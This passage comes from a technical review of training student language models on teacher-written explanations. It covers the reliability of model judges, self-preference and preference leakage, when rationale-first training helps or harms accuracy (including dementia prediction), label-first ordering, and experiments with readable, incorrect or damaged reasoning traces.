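These models are old and fairly small, and many of the automatic rationales were fragments such as "stated that, based", so the results are weak evidence of how a frontier model would judge a written explanation. Only one expert rated the documents, so we can't tell whether a second expert would have agreed with the first more than Llama did.

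### Good reasons for wrong verdicts

When a developer asks a model judge to explain a doubtful score, the reasons it gives usually support the score whether or not it is right. In *PRIMEAPE*, human annotators and twelve model judges compared pairs of texts, chose the better one or declared a tie, and explained their choices. The researchers then showed other annotators 390 of the models' rationales, in English, Norwegian or Urdu, without the texts, and asked which verdict each rationale supported.

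When a model's verdict was wrong, the annotators inferred that verdict from 87% of the rationales and the correct one from 2%. For most of the remaining 11%, they couldn't tell. A verdict counted as wrong if it differed from one human annotator's choice, which a second person had reviewed, so some of these verdicts may have been defensible. Requesting rationales slightly improved the verdicts when the models judged all five criteria at once and slightly worsened them when the models judged each criterion separately.

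Labels can change both a model's verdict and its reasons. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five small open-weight models pairs of summaries with essentially the same content, labeled as the work of a language model or of an older program. They first swapped the labels and then revealed the true ones. The models changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases. When the models had to quote evidence for each criterion first, and then score the summaries from those notes alone, the figure fell to between 5% and 22%. Part of this drop may come from the models declaring more ties, and the study reports no confidence intervals, but the method is easy to try.

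Adding more judges does not help much because models make many of the same mistakes. The five best judges in *PRIMEAPE*, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an average kappa of 0.46 with each other and 0.28 with people. When one of them was wrong, another was also wrong 69% of the time. Their majority vote did slightly worse than the best single judge. Models from the same family agreed about as much as models from different families (0.30 and 0.29), so choosing judges from several companies would not have made their errors much more independent.

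### One family as author, filter and examiner

Suppose a developer uses three models from the same company: one to write the reference explanations, one to discard those it scores poorly, and one to grade the student, perhaps by comparing its explanations with the references. If all three models favor the same style, the teacher writes in it, the filter removes explanations that don't use it, the student learns it, and the judge rewards it. Similarly, if all three have learned the false rule that light things float, an explanation based on that rule gets through every stage. The student's scores could keep rising without its explanations improving.

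*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model favors a student trained on its own answers when it acts as a judge. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a small student model on each set of answers. The three teacher models then judged the students against each other. Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student over Gemini's 60% of the time, while Gemini picks GPT-4o's student 40% of the time. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% higher than that. The leakage score averages this excess over the two students, so it would be 20% if Gemini favored its own student equally.

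| Relation between the teacher and the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models in the same series | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

These figures are for students with seven billion parameters, taught by GPT-4o and Gemini or by models trained on their output. The effect did not appear for GPT-4o and Llama, whose score was about zero. The judges could not recognize their own students' answers, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time, so each had distinctive habits. In a later test, rewriting the answers to neutralize their style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on open-ended tasks such as writing. The answers were not rationales, but explanations also leave plenty of room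 for style.

Current models also favor their own text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing physicians and then rank all eight answers to each question with the sources hidden. They compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that same answer, which holds the answer's quality constant. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average, with a range from 0.32 for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

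Neither removing the scoring rubric nor revealing the models' names fixed the judges' preference for their own answers. The preference averaged 1.26 places without the rubric, and revealing the names reduced it only from 1.24 to 1.15. Judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than other judges did, but this figure includes their own answers, so it doesn't show how they rank other models in the family. The physicians' review of the answers is incomplete, and a model that disagrees with the other seven about its own answer could in principle be right.

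Other studies find less self-preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference among judges for their own text over other models' text, and describes the effect in earlier research as real but small, varied and mostly due to style. In one study it cites, eight of 20 judges favored their own text in pairs of equal quality, and nine favored the other text. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared models' scores with human ratings and found no preference for a judge's own model family in any of three families. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), self-preference disappeared when ten models judged selections from a shared list, which left no room for an individual writing style.

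The size of the bias depends on the judge and the task, so a developer can't assume a standard correction. Style seems to explain much of the bias, and a student trained on a teacher's explanations also learns the teacher's style. Li and colleagues found that adjusting a judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced its bias towards related students from 17.8 to 7.3 points, while prompting the judge to avoid the bias did not help. The safest course is to choose a judge unrelated to the teacher and check it against human ratings of the student's explanations, because even an unrelated judge may share the teacher's mistakes, as the *PRIMEAPE* results suggest.

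### Where model judges are useful

Model judges are better at ranking sources of explanations than at judging single ones. GPT-5.4 reasoned about the human rights cases under three sets of instructions. The law students gave it an average of 4.45 for comprehensiveness when an expert had described the legal steps, 4.22 when it had worked them out from the court's guide, and 3.95 when it had no guidance. The model judges' averages were 4.13, 4.00 and 3.61. All three students and all three model judges ranked the sets of instructions in the same order, and the gap between best and worst was almost the same for both groups. Part of the difference in quality was easy to notice, because GPT-5.4 sometimes left out a step when it had no guidance.

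A ranking can also stay the same despite self-preference if the differences between models are large enough. In the medical study, Claude Opus 5 had an average rank of 1.89 across all eight judges, and the two Qwen models came last at 6.52 and 6.99. The other five were between 3.37 and 4.62, a range about as wide as the average self-preference, so their order could easily change with a different panel of judges. Length could also explain small differences, since an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average.

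An imperfect judge can still be a useful filter. Suppose 9% of a teacher's explanations are faulty, and a model judge catches 60% of those but also rejects 5% of the sound ones. Discarding everything it rejects would remove about a tenth of the training set, and nearly half of the discarded explanations would be sound. But the share of faulty explanations in the rest would fall from 9% to about 4%, without anyone reading 105,000 texts. The developer would still need experts to read a sample, because only experts can establish how many errors the judge catches.

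## When training on explanations helps or harms a student's answers

The third premise is that a student trained on explanations does better than one trained on answers alone. Early evidence was mixed. Ho and colleagues' largest student did better with rationales on seven of twelve tasks and worse on the other five. Later studies used more tasks and much stronger teachers, but some of the losses remained.

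### Gains in mathematics, losses elsewhere

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, compared the two kinds of training on 18 datasets, ranging from school mathematics to the sentiment of product reviews. The teacher, GPT-3.5, wrote a rationale for each question without seeing the label and had up to ten attempts to reach the correct answer. Zhu and colleagues kept the rationales that led to correct answers. For each dataset, they trained one copy of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on rationale-first targets and another on labels alone. At test time each student answered every question ten times, and its most frequent answer counted.

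Rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on all four mathematics datasets and also helped on two sets of science exam questions, but they lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 datasets. Some losses were trivial, such as 0.2 points on one set of reviews. Accuracy fell by 9.2 points on QQP, which asks whether two questions posted on the website Quora mean the same thing. That loss shrank to 4.7 points when Zhu and colleagues searched for the best training settings for each student, so unsuitable settings explain about half of it.

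A quality check had not revealed this. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o read 20 rationales from each dataset, 360 in all, and decide whether the steps helped to reach the correct answer. GPT-4o judged only one unhelpful, and a human reviewer disagreed with that judgment. But GPT-4o could see the correct answer, so the check tested only whether each rationale supported that answer, not what a student would learn from writing such rationales.

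The gains were largest where the label-only student was weakest. Zhu and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results:

gain = 0.673 − 0.803 × A

where A is the label-only student's accuracy. (The published formula has a plus sign, which contradicts the trend they describe.) The line crosses zero at an accuracy of about 84%, so it predicts that rationales will do harm on tasks that the label-only student mostly gets right.

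The correlation is very strong (0.93), partly because the gain is the rationale-first student's accuracy minus A, so a higher A automatically lowers it. Adding A to both sides of the line's equation gives a predicted accuracy for the rationale-first student of 0.673 + 0.197 × A, which is between 67% and 87% for any task. Zhu and colleagues also measured difficulty by how much reasoning an untrained Llama 2 wrote for each task, which avoids this problem, and the correlation with the gain was 0.71. When they used the length of GPT-3.5's reasoning instead, the correlation was zero. Difficulty is therefore only a rough guide to whether rationales will help.

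Rationales also brought the students' confidence closer to their accuracy on 12 of the 18 tasks, and accuracy must have fallen on at least five of those 12. Zhu and colleagues measured a student's confidence as the share of its ten answers that agreed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 58 points for the label-only student and under 4 points for the rationale-first student.

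To see what went wrong, Zhu and colleagues collected 100 questions that only the label-only student had answered correctly. The other student's reasoning was wrong or missed the point in 75 cases, and mostly restated the question in 23. The answer failed to follow from the reasoning in only two cases. One question said that Jeffrey watches television later than Hunter every night because one of them wakes up late, and asked who wakes up late. The student wrote that Jeffrey stays up later because the other person wakes up late, and chose Hunter.

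GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 date from 2023 and are far behind current models. Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment on six datasets with other students and two stronger teachers, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old too. Training on the teachers' rationales still made the students' answers worse on some tasks.

### Predicting dementia

The best recent evidence of harm comes from medicine. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 as the teacher and trained students to predict whether a person would be diagnosed with dementia within five years. The data came from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Each person's history lists diagnoses, cognitive test results and habits, with the person's age at each. The histories are sparse, averaging 17.7 of 1,167 possible entries.

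GPT-5.4 received each history with the correct label and explained why that outcome was plausible, using only evidence in the record. It wrote one set of rationales as paragraphs of six to eight sentences and another as three short steps. Su and colleagues then compared rationale-first training on each set with label-only training. They varied the amount of data (three sizes), the learning rate (four), the student (Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen3-8B) and how the student picks its tokens (seven settings). With three target formats, that makes 504 configurations but only 72 separately trained models, because each model ran under all seven token-picking settings. The very high statistical significance that the paper reports is therefore exaggerated, though the difference itself is large.

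Su and colleagues measured performance mainly by ROC-AUC. This is the probability that the student gives a randomly chosen person who developed dementia a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that everyone who developed dementia scored higher than everyone who did not.

| Training target | Mean ROC-AUC | Best configuration |
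|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 0.734 | 0.849 |
| Rationale-first, paragraph | 0.604 | 0.698 |
| Rationale-first, three steps | 0.592 | 0.693 |

Even the best rationale-first student did worse than the median label-only student, which scored 0.755. More data did not close the gap, since increasing the training set from about 1,500 examples to 15,300 raised the mean score of label-only students by 0.065 and that of paragraph students by only 0.030, and made no clear difference to three-step students. Qwen3-8B, which its makers designed for reasoning, did better than Qwen2.5-7B when trained on labels alone but worse when trained on either kind of rationale.

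Poor explanations are an obvious possible cause, so Su and colleagues had a clinical expert rate a sample of them. The average scores, apparently out of 10, ranged from 7.00 to 8.67 for logic, biomedical correctness, relevance to dementia and fidelity to the record. This is weak evidence that the explanations were good, because only one expert rated them and the paper does not give the sample size. The averages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests a very small sample, perhaps six explanations for each sex.

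A larger panel might well have agreed with the expert, but the explanations could still have been poor training material. The expert judged whether each explanation made medical sense for the person it described, but to predict dementia, a student has to learn what distinguishes people who develop it from those who don't. For example, an explanation can correctly link someone's high blood pressure to their later dementia, even though many people with high blood pressure never develop dementia.

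The students' errors fit this account. The best label-only student raised its risk scores most for conditions such as delirium, Parkinson's disease and cerebrovascular disease. The best paragraph-trained student kept some of these but also gave weight to signs of general ill health, such as duodenal ulcers and disorders of the cornea. It raised 86 false alarms and missed 112 cases, compared with 26 and 98 for the label-only student. It also predicted that some people would not develop dementia because their records contained no dementia diagnosis. No one's record contained one, since the histories stop at least a year before the first such diagnosis. GPT-5.4's instructions for people who stayed healthy had suggested explaining that the record lacked strong indicators, and the student seems to have picked up this argument without learning when it applies.

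Su and colleagues also put five example histories, each with a GPT-5.4 rationale and a risk estimate, in the prompts of untrained models. The mean ROC-AUC rose to 0.648, from 0.563 when the models reasoned without examples. Su and colleagues conclude that the rationales contain useful information. They may be right, but they did not test the same five histories with only the risk estimates, so the improvement may not be due to the rationales. Strikingly, the five examples gave a higher average than training on thousands of rationales, although the two sets of scores were calculated differently.

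### A possible flaw in the measurement

Part of the gap may come from how Su and colleagues scored the students. A student's overall probability for a label is an average over all the explanations it might write:

p(y | x) = Σ p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

where the sum runs over every possible rationale r. A label-only student estimates the left side directly. A rationale-first student writes one explanation, and its score then depends on that explanation alone. If the explanation ends by calling dementia likely, the student will give a score near 1, however uncertain it was when it started writing.

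Suppose Ann's true risk is 30% and Bob's is 10%. A perfect label-only student scores them 0.3 and 0.1, so it always ranks them correctly. A rationale-first student with the same knowledge might write an alarming explanation for Ann 30% of the time and for Bob 10% of the time, and score a person 1 after an alarming explanation and 0 otherwise. It would rank Ann higher 27% of the time, rank Bob higher 7% of the time and tie them 66% of the time. Ties count as half, so its ROC-AUC for this pair would be 0.27 + 0.33 = 0.60. Averaging the scores from many explanations would raise the ROC-AUC towards 1.

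The measure is sensitive to the settings for picking tokens. In the study, label-only students scored about 0.768 under most settings but only 0.615 under one. These students write nothing before the label, so that setting could not have changed their reasoning. It probably gave many people the same extreme score.

A small check on heart disease suggests the same. The label-only student ranked patients better (ROC-AUC of 0.669 against 0.632), but at the standard cut-off it identified only 2.9% of the cases, compared with 12.3% for the rationale-first student. The better choice therefore depends on whether a clinic wants to rank patients or flag them.

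The flaw cannot explain all of the harm. The extra false alarms in the dementia study are errors in the final predictions, which do not depend on fine differences between scores. Zhu and colleagues' student models also lost accuracy on many tasks, even with voting across ten explanations per question.

### Putting the answer first

Su and colleagues then moved the label to the front of the target and left the text of the paragraph rationales unchanged.

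| ROC-AUC | Label-only | Rationale-first | Label-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.782 | 0.738 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.771 | 0.676 | 0.788 |

The label-first students did at least as well as the label-only ones, but it is unclear whether they did better. The test set had 853 people, and the error counts imply that 189 of them developed dementia, so each score has a standard error of roughly 0.02. The gap between the two orders is larger and appears in both students.

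*Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2024) had already found the same effect of order on a different kind of task. Wadhwa and colleagues trained three small students (GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B) on multiple-choice questions about common sense and elementary science. The teacher, Mistral-7B, wrote each rationale with the correct answer in its prompt. They placed the rationales before or after the label, then repeated both experiments with the words of each rationale in random order. The table gives the average accuracy of the three students.

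| Training target | CommonsenseQA | OBQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 66.5% | 58.4% | 69.8% |
| Rationale-first | 69.5% | 66.4% | 73.7% |
| Label-first | 72.0% | 70.6% | 76.9% |
| Rationale-first, words shuffled | 26.6% | 38.5% | 32.9% |
| Label-first, words shuffled | 71.0% | 69.0% | 76.0% |

Shuffling the words of the rationale severely reduced accuracy when the rationale came before the label. Accuracy on QuaRel was 32.9%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between its two options, so the students must often have failed to give a usable answer. When the rationale came after the label, shuffled rationales worked nearly as well as intact ones, and every student still beat its label-only counterpart on every test.

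A label-first student therefore doesn't need to learn an argument to benefit. Wadhwa and colleagues found that keeping only the 15 tokens that most influenced a model's answer worked as well as keeping the whole rationale, which averaged about 36 tokens. Fifteen words chosen only because they resembled the label in meaning gave no benefit. On QuaRel, they also asked people to choose up to 15 words needed to answer the question. People found some of what was useful for training but missed a good deal of it. Their words raised GPT-2's accuracy from 59.1% to 67.1%, while the automatically chosen tokens raised it to 71.3%.

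Explanations after the label may also work partly by preventing overconfidence. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter student to score conversations for naturalness, completeness and relevance, with or without an explanation of each score. Explanations lowered the student's loss on new conversations in all 18 comparisons. Some sequences of random words that shared vocabulary with the real explanations also lowered it. Students trained only on labels often began to overfit after one pass through the data, fitting the training examples more closely while getting worse on new ones. Having other text to learn seems to have slowed this. But the labels were scores produced by other models, and loss can fall because predictions become more cautious, even if no more of them are correct.

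The two studies that directly compared the orders got different results for rationale-first training. It beat label-only training in all nine of Wadhwa and colleagues' comparisons but did much worse in the dementia study. One reason may be that some of Mistral's rationales open with the answer. A sample rationale about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can pitch a baseball faster begins "The answer is B because", so a student trained on it learns to give the answer before the reasoning, as in label-first training. Common-sense rationales are also short, and a single fact often settles the question.

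### Why explanations before the answer can do harm

There are currently three proposed explanations for the harm. Label-first training removes or weakens all three causes at once, so telling them apart requires other experiments.

A student trained to explain before it answers may go wrong because in use it has to predict the label from its own explanation instead of the teacher's. Zhu and colleagues' error analysis supports this account, since 98 of the 100 wrong answers followed faulty or empty reasoning. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) gives another example, from students that judge whether a picture and its caption are harmful together. One picture shows a printer with the phrase "look like a million bucks." The student noticed both but explained them as a message of financial empowerment, missed the hint at counterfeiting and called the post benign. On the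 main test, training on labels and rationales gave an F1 score of 78.4, roughly ten points below training on labels alone.

Zhu and colleagues also replaced the rationales for three tasks with meaningless tokens of the same average length, and the harm disappeared. The harm must therefore have come from the content of the explanations, not from having text before the answer.

Hindsight is another possible cause. GPT-5.4 knew who would develop dementia when it wrote its explanations, but the student had to write similar ones without knowing. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* found that training on reasoning written with the answer shown seriously harmed student models' performance in mathematics, so hindsight can matter. But explanations also did harm in Zhu and colleagues' study, where GPT-3.5 wrote them without seeing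 the labels. Hindsight doesn't always cause harm either, since Wadhwa and colleagues' rationales were written with the labels shown and helped whether they were placed before or after the answer.

The evidence from Zhu and colleagues is slightly weaker than it looks. A teacher with ten attempts at a yes-or-no question will almost always reach the right answer, even by guessing, so their filter still allowed some hindsight. Su and colleagues did not try the direct test for dementia, which would be to have GPT-5.4 predict without the label and then train a student on the explanations of its correct predictions.

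The remaining possible cause is the loss. If every token is equally hard to predict, a one-token label after a 100-token rationale makes up about 1% of an unweighted loss. Its share can be even smaller in practice. If the rationale ends by saying that dementia is likely, the student can easily predict the label from that sentence alone, and the label's loss falls almost to zero. The student then learns only indirectly, through the wording of the explanation, how the history relates to the outcome.

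The label's small share of the loss cannot be the whole cause, because the label is also one token in 101 when it comes first, and students trained on those targets did well. Students trained on mathematics also made large gains with similarly lopsided targets. The important factor seems to be whether the student can read the label off the text before it. It can't when the label comes first, so it has to learn something about the history from the label's small share of the loss.

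The experiment with meaningless tokens does not settle this point, because a student soon learns to predict such tokens perfectly. They then add nothing to the loss, and the label again accounts for nearly all of it. A better test keeps a real explanation but calculates the loss only on the answer. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to intervene, includes a version of this test. Training this way preserved the model's reasoning but did not improve its decisions in hard cases. However, the model had produced the reasoning traces itself, and all of them had already led to the correct decision, so there was little left to learn from the answer. Su and colleagues leave it to future work to test losses that give the label more weight.

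The student's reliance on its own explanation is the best supported of the three. Hindsight and the imbalance in the loss probably make it worse by teaching the student how to write persuasive explanations but not which outcome to argue for.

### Where explanations have helped

Reliance on written reasoning also makes rationales very useful in mathematics. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so a label-only student has to solve a multi-step problem almost in one go. A rationale-first student can write down an intermediate result and use it in the next step. Predicting dementia, however, depends on many weak signals that a model can weigh together, and a paragraph that names a handful of them leaves out most of the evidence.

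Better evidence in the explanations can partly make up for this. In *TLRD*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained students on rows of data about loan applicants, hospital patients and others. As in the dementia study, the teacher saw the correct label when writing each rationale, and the rationale came before the label in the training text. But the teacher also saw statistics for each outcome and 16 similar cases, and had to compare the person with both. According to one explanation, a certain document was on file for 77.8% of applicants who defaulted and 70.4% of those who did not. The dementia rationales lacked this kind of comparison.

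In predicting loan defaults, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma student had an F1 score of 25.7 when trained on these rationales and 20.0 when trained on ordinary ones. When the teacher saw the extra evidence but didn't have to follow a set structure in its explanations, the student scored 21.4, so the evidence helped little unless the teacher had to use it systematically. The advantage was less consistent for predicting diamond prices, where written comparisons are a poor substitute for precise calculation.

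These results show that some rationales are much better than others for rationale-first training, but not that rationales beat labels. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that label-only training achieves competitive accuracy, and they object to it mainly because the student stops giving reliable explanations. XGBoost, a conventional program that learns only from labels, scored 29.8 on the loan data, so a bank that needs only the prediction would do better with it.

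Results on open-ended tasks are also mixed. In *MUSE*, Cohen and Hope (2026) extracted problems, solutions and the authors' reasons for the solutions from scientific papers, then trained two 32-billion-parameter models to propose solutions to new problems. Both models also went through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model's better attempts. GPT-5 compared two versions of Qwen3-32B and rated the one trained with reasons better on 63% of the problems and the one trained on solutions alone better on 21%. The reasons made no significant difference to the other model, a version of Qwen that had already been trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1.

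Qwen3-32B did better when trained on reasons and solutions than on solutions alone, but the untrained model produced the best solutions. On a ten-point scale for novelty, the untrained model scored 4.21, the version trained on solutions 3.09 and the version trained on reasons and solutions 3.80. The scores for technical detail followed the same pattern. Including the reasons prevented more than half of the damage from training.

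Sometimes the answer already contains most of what a rationale could teach. Elaraby, Elhady and Litman (2026), in *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization*, trained students of four sizes to summarize court opinions and measured how many important arguments the summaries covered. Adding the teacher's reasoning traces to its summaries changed the score by −0.004 to +0.012 on a 0-to-1 scale. Unlike a label such as "yes", a 250-word summary already shows the student which arguments the teacher selected.

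The premise therefore holds only for some tasks. Rationale-first training is a good choice when the answer takes several steps and the student can learn to do them correctly. For classification tasks with plenty of labeled examples, label-first training is the safer way to use explanations, and a label-only student is an essential comparison. However, a label-first student explains whatever label it has predicted, so if it wrongly predicts dementia, it will go on to explain why dementia is likely.

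A student can also learn to reason before it answers without copying explanations. In *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, a student rewarded for correct verdicts reached an F1 score of 95.8 on the main test, compared with 90.0 for a student trained only on labels. On another set of harmful posts, the rewarded student scored only 55.0, compared with 74.2 for the label-only student. Adding a reward for sound reasoning raised the rewarded student's score on that set to 77.0.

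## Which explanations a student learns most from

Some rationales teach a student much better than others, so a developer needs a way to choose between them. The fourth premise is that developers should use the explanations people rate highest, from the strongest teacher available. These two criteria can conflict, because a strong reasoning model may write traces that people find tiresome to read.

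### Traces that people found hard to follow

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested whether the reasoning that people find easiest to follow is also the best to train on. Their questions came from CoTemp QA, a dataset about events that overlap in time. Each question lists dated facts about a person. One asks who else employed Stine Bosse while she worked for TDC between September 2004 and February 2006. The answer is Tryg and Alka, where she worked from 2002 to 2011.

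They compared four kinds of reasoning text. The first was traces from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. R1's trace goes through the list one employer at a time, rules out Paramount Pictures as too early and IBM as too late, and then tries to interpret the singular "employer" in the question, since two employers fit. GPT-4o-mini wrote the second kind, a summary of R1's trace in under 100 words, and the third, an explanation of R1's answer. A program wrote the fourth kind by filling in two template sentences. One names the type of overlap ("during"), and the other copies the relevant facts from the question, so these traces are correct by construction.

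The researchers recruited 100 people in the United States and showed each kind of text to 25 of them. Everyone saw the same five questions, each with an answer and reasoning, and rated statements about the reasoning from 1 to 5.

| | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Rule-built traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
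| It helped me understand the model's conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| It had no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| It was consistent with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

Bhambri and colleagues call these figures medians, but they are probably averages, because whole-number ratings can't have a median of 3.48. They also report rank tests in a shorter paper on the same ratings, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025). These tests imply that if we pick one reader of R1's traces and one reader of the rule-built traces at random, the second reader gives the higher interpretability rating about 74% of the time, counting ties as half.

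They also trained two Llama and two Qwen models, with one to eight billion parameters, as students on each of the four kinds of text. R1's traces, which people rated lowest, gave the highest accuracy for every student except Qwen3-8B. The rule-built traces, which people rated highest, gave the lowest accuracy.

The rule-built traces may teach badly because they leave out intermediate steps, which also makes them easy to read. To answer one of these questions, a student has to compare several date ranges. R1's trace includes these comparisons, so a student can learn to write them out too. The rule-built trace starts with their result, so the student has to solve the problem before it writes the first sentence. Bhambri and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with how rationales help in mathematics.

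The study covers only one task, and the four kinds of text differ in length and author as well as in readability. The training sets probably differed too, because the researchers kept only the questions that R1 had answered correctly, while a program can build a trace for any question. So the results can't show that readability itself does harm. A better test would be to rewrite R1's traces in clear prose, keeping every comparison, and train one student on each version.

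The participants also rated how easy the reasoning was to follow, which is only one quality people value in an explanation. The researchers classify two of the statements under faithfulness, but they cover gaps and agreement with the given facts, which have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Judges who looked for sound evidence, like those in the MentaLLaMA study, might have ranked the four kinds differently.

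### Correct and deliberately incorrect traces

In a separate experiment, Bhambri and colleagues changed only whether the rule-built traces were correct. They put the wrong type of overlap and a wrong fact into the two sentences but kept the correct answer after them. They did the same for MARCO, a dataset of questions that people typed into the search engine Bing, along with passages that may answer them, and for bAbI, which tests simple skills such as counting and deduction.

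| Dataset and student | Label-only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp QA, Llama 3.2 1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp QA, Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO, Llama 3.2 1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI, Llama 3.2 1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

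Training on incorrect traces gave better results in three of the seven comparisons, and training on correct ones did in the other four. Each dataset had between 376 and 1,000 test questions, so differences of less than about four points could easily be due to chance. Of the larger differences, two favored incorrect traces, both on CoTemp QA, and three favored correct ones. The eight-billion-parameter student did better with correct traces, as one would expect, but the difference was too small to be conclusive.

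A student can learn more from incorrect traces than from correct ones, probably because the correct traces contain the answer. In the example above, the copied facts name Tryg and Alka, so the student learns to take its answer from its own trace, and if it copies the wrong fact, it gives the wrong answer. An incorrect trace doesn't help predict the answer, so the student has to learn to get it from the question, much as a student trained only on labels does.

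The results on CoTemp QA fit this account. All three students trained on incorrect traces scored within four points of their counterparts trained only on labels. For the two smaller students, Bhambri and colleagues found no significant link between whether the trace was correct and whether the answer was. These students seem to have learned to ignore their own traces. So the experiment shows that false reasoning can be harmless when the student can reach the answer another way, which is a much weaker claim than that students learn from false reasoning.

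### Damaged traces

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, studied longer traces, in which the student has to work through the problem. They took 4,618 traces with correct answers from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model. Each trace has a long exploratory part, with false starts and corrections, followed by a tidy solution. The researchers damaged the traces in various ways and trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

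| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the untrained student) | 54.2% |
| Original traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| A third of the steps shuffled | 62.3% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
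| All exploratory steps deleted | 49.5% |
| All exploratory steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

Li and colleagues report an average of 56.7% for the untrained student, but its four scores average 54.2%. Small differences in the table mean little because one of the four tests, the AIME 2024 competition, has only 30 problems. Three of those problems account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points that the student's average fell after training on wrong answers.

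Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and its content hardly does. The order of the steps clearly matters, since shuffling all of them removed nearly the whole benefit. Over 92% of that student's responses opened with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", when it had written nothing yet to reconsider. (When the rationale comes after the label, as Wadhwa and colleagues found, even shuffling every word does little harm.)

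The conclusion about content is harder to accept, because the student's performance collapsed when every digit was replaced. A simple calculation suggests why the student could still learn when 70% of the digits were replaced. A random replacement matches the original digit one time in ten, so the correct digit still appears 30% + 7% = 37% of the time, and each of the nine wrong digits appears 7% of the time. A student that learns these probabilities still gives the correct digit the highest one. When all the digits are random, each has a probability of 10%, so the student can't learn any arithmetic from them.

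If this is right, students can tolerate random errors because they cancel out, while consistent errors do not. A student trained on hundreds of rationales containing the false rule that light things float would learn that rule as the most probable continuation and apply it to logs and coins. Experiments that replace digits at random don't measure the harm from consistent errors.

The row for deleted steps is the most relevant to choosing explanations. With those steps removed, only the final solution and its step-by-step explanation remain. Most readers would probably pick this part, but the student did worse after training on it than with no training at all. Li and colleagues got a similar result with short solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, a public collection. Training on these lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 84.8% to 70.4%, while training on the long traces raised it to 89.2%.

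A tidy solution can still be wrong. Li and colleagues print a short response to a question about how many integers n make a certain expression a real number. The response has six steps with neat headings, but it derives two contradictory conditions, drops one of them and gives the answer as 100 instead of 901.

Part of the benefit of long traces comes from the length of the student's own responses. After training on them, the student wrote an average of 15,902 tokens per AIME problem, compared with 825 before. The extra tokens gave it far more room to calculate and catch its mistakes, but the developer has to pay for them every time someone asks a question.

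### Traces with natural errors

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used mistakes that a teacher model had made by itself, because real teachers don't make random typing errors. Qwen3-4B wrote 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. Of these solutions, 22,222 reached the correct answer and 25,778 did not. The researchers trained four student models on each set.

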